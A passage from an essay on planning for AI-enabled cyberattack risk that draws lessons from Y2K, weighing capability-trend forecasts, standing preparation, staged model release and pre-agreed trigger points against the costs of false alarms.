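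The faster estimate has done better so far. In February 2026 METR estimated a task length of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while a seven-month doubling time would have given just over three hours. The uncertainty range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few long tasks left that the model could not do. Trend forecasts therefore get less precise just as models become capable enough to cause concern, unless testers keep adding harder tasks.

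Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview may have been up to thirteen months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, which is a more direct measure of how wrong such a forecast can be. A planner could treat this as a margin of error and aim to finish at least a year before the trend reaches the dangerous level. Moynihan wanted roughly the same margin for testing before 2000, in case repairs went wrong. A planner today needs one margin for faulty repairs and another for faulty forecasts.

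Even a perfect trend would predict only when AI will gain an ability, not when someone will use it to attack. Seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, researchers were still finding flaws much faster than attackers were using them. Mosca's inequality for encryption has the same limit, because its corresponding term is the year when a machine can break the old algorithms, not the year when someone will use one to do so.

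### Ways to gain time

**Acting at a lower threshold** means starting work before a test shows that the danger is real. Suppose a company sets its trigger at the level it expects models to reach 12 months before they become dangerous. If the next model arrives seven months ahead of the trend, the company still has five months to prepare. With a trigger at the dangerous level, it would have no time to prepare.

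This approach produces more false alarms. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm, they are worth having whenever the chance of that harm is above one in 1,000. A company that followed this rule perfectly could still find that the great majority of its safeguards had been unnecessary. Critics would have many examples to cite, and the public might stop listening, as some people did after Y2K. The direct burdens of the 2025 biological safeguards were the engineering work and some refusals to scientists with legitimate questions, though Anthropic tried to limit the refusals to a narrow range of topics. If the alarm was false, the loss was modest. Delaying a useful medical product could cause a much larger loss, so the same low threshold would not suit every response.

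**Standing preparation** shortens the time a defence takes. It includes an up-to-date inventory of software, automatic updates, staff who can test a patch quickly, and equipment that can accept new encryption. In the model with constant risk, cutting a defence from 36 months to 12 raises the chance of finishing in time from 22% to 61%, even if nobody learns more about the date. Dash suggested going further and asking whether a task needs software at all, or whether a device needs to be online, since a disconnected pump is safe from remote attack however capable the next AI model is.

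Organisations that prepare too little have to pay for a rush. Bank of America spent more than $100 million and hired 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*). The contractors worked through patches and other fixes (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). The bank would have had to repair many of these flaws anyway, so better preparation would have saved only part of the money. But in September Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, spoke of companies around the world engaged in a "tsunami of patching", IANS reported. Those companies were presumably competing for the same specialists.

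If the alarm is false, standing preparation still costs money every year. An owner spending $10 million a year would spend an average of $20 million before a harm that took two years on average to arrive, but would keep paying indefinitely if the harm never came. Much of the work is useful anyway, because inventories and prompt updates also protect against human attackers and ordinary breakdowns. The harder problem is persuading anyone to keep paying. After 2000, the Air Force had an inventory of its systems but no fixed date to justify the expense of maintaining it.

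**Staged release** gives defenders access to a model before its general release. If harm cannot begin until a general release two months from now, the chance of finishing a 12-month defence in time rises only from 61% to 66% in the constant-risk model. For a three-month defence, such as writing and installing an urgent patch, it rises from 88% to 96%. Two months is close to the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. A head start this short therefore helps most with quick repairs and does little for an organisation that has to replace its old systems.

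Even these gains depend on attackers not having another equally capable model, and by mid-May 2026 they could use GPT-5.5. The company that controls a staged release also decides who can protect themselves first. Dash feared that other AI companies would play favourites, and large technology firms are easier to choose as partners than the volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program.

A false alarm mainly harms the people who have to wait weeks or months for a useful product. The developer also loses sales, and partners gain an advantage over competitors, so there is some basis for Strom's worry that safety measures could help a few large companies control the market. These harms grow as the delay gets longer, so a staged release of a few weeks is much easier to justify on weak evidence than one of several years.

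**Agreed trigger points** are commitments to take a particular action when a test reaches a particular result. They can do part of what the calendar did for Y2K, because managers decide in advance what they will do rather than starting to argue about it when a product is ready for sale. Bank examiners used dates this way in 1999. A bank that had not finished its tests by 30 June knew that a formal order might follow.

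A trigger works only for a danger that someone has thought of, and Anthropic's policy had no trigger that required the company to withhold Mythos Preview for its hacking ability. A company can also change its own rules, though it could not have changed the date of the year 2000 rollover. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, partly because its competitors were not bound by it.

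Triggers are stronger when several companies accept them and outsiders run the tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company will bring in third-party evaluators, according to IANS. Outside testers would reduce the problem Congress had with Y2K, when federal agencies reported their own progress. The testers would still need access to a model before its release and enough time to test it, and a company in a hurry has reasons to limit both.

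A strict trigger can do harm if it responds to a false alarm, because people have given up some of their freedom to ignore the trigger. The American restrictions of June 2026, for example, took Mythos 5 away from security teams. An agreement could reduce this harm by requiring a quick second test that compares the model with those already public, and by letting defenders keep their access in the meantime. It could also end each restriction on a set date unless somebody renews it. The Fed's special lending facility for Y2K was set from the start to close on 7 April 2000, and nobody had to prove first that the danger was over.
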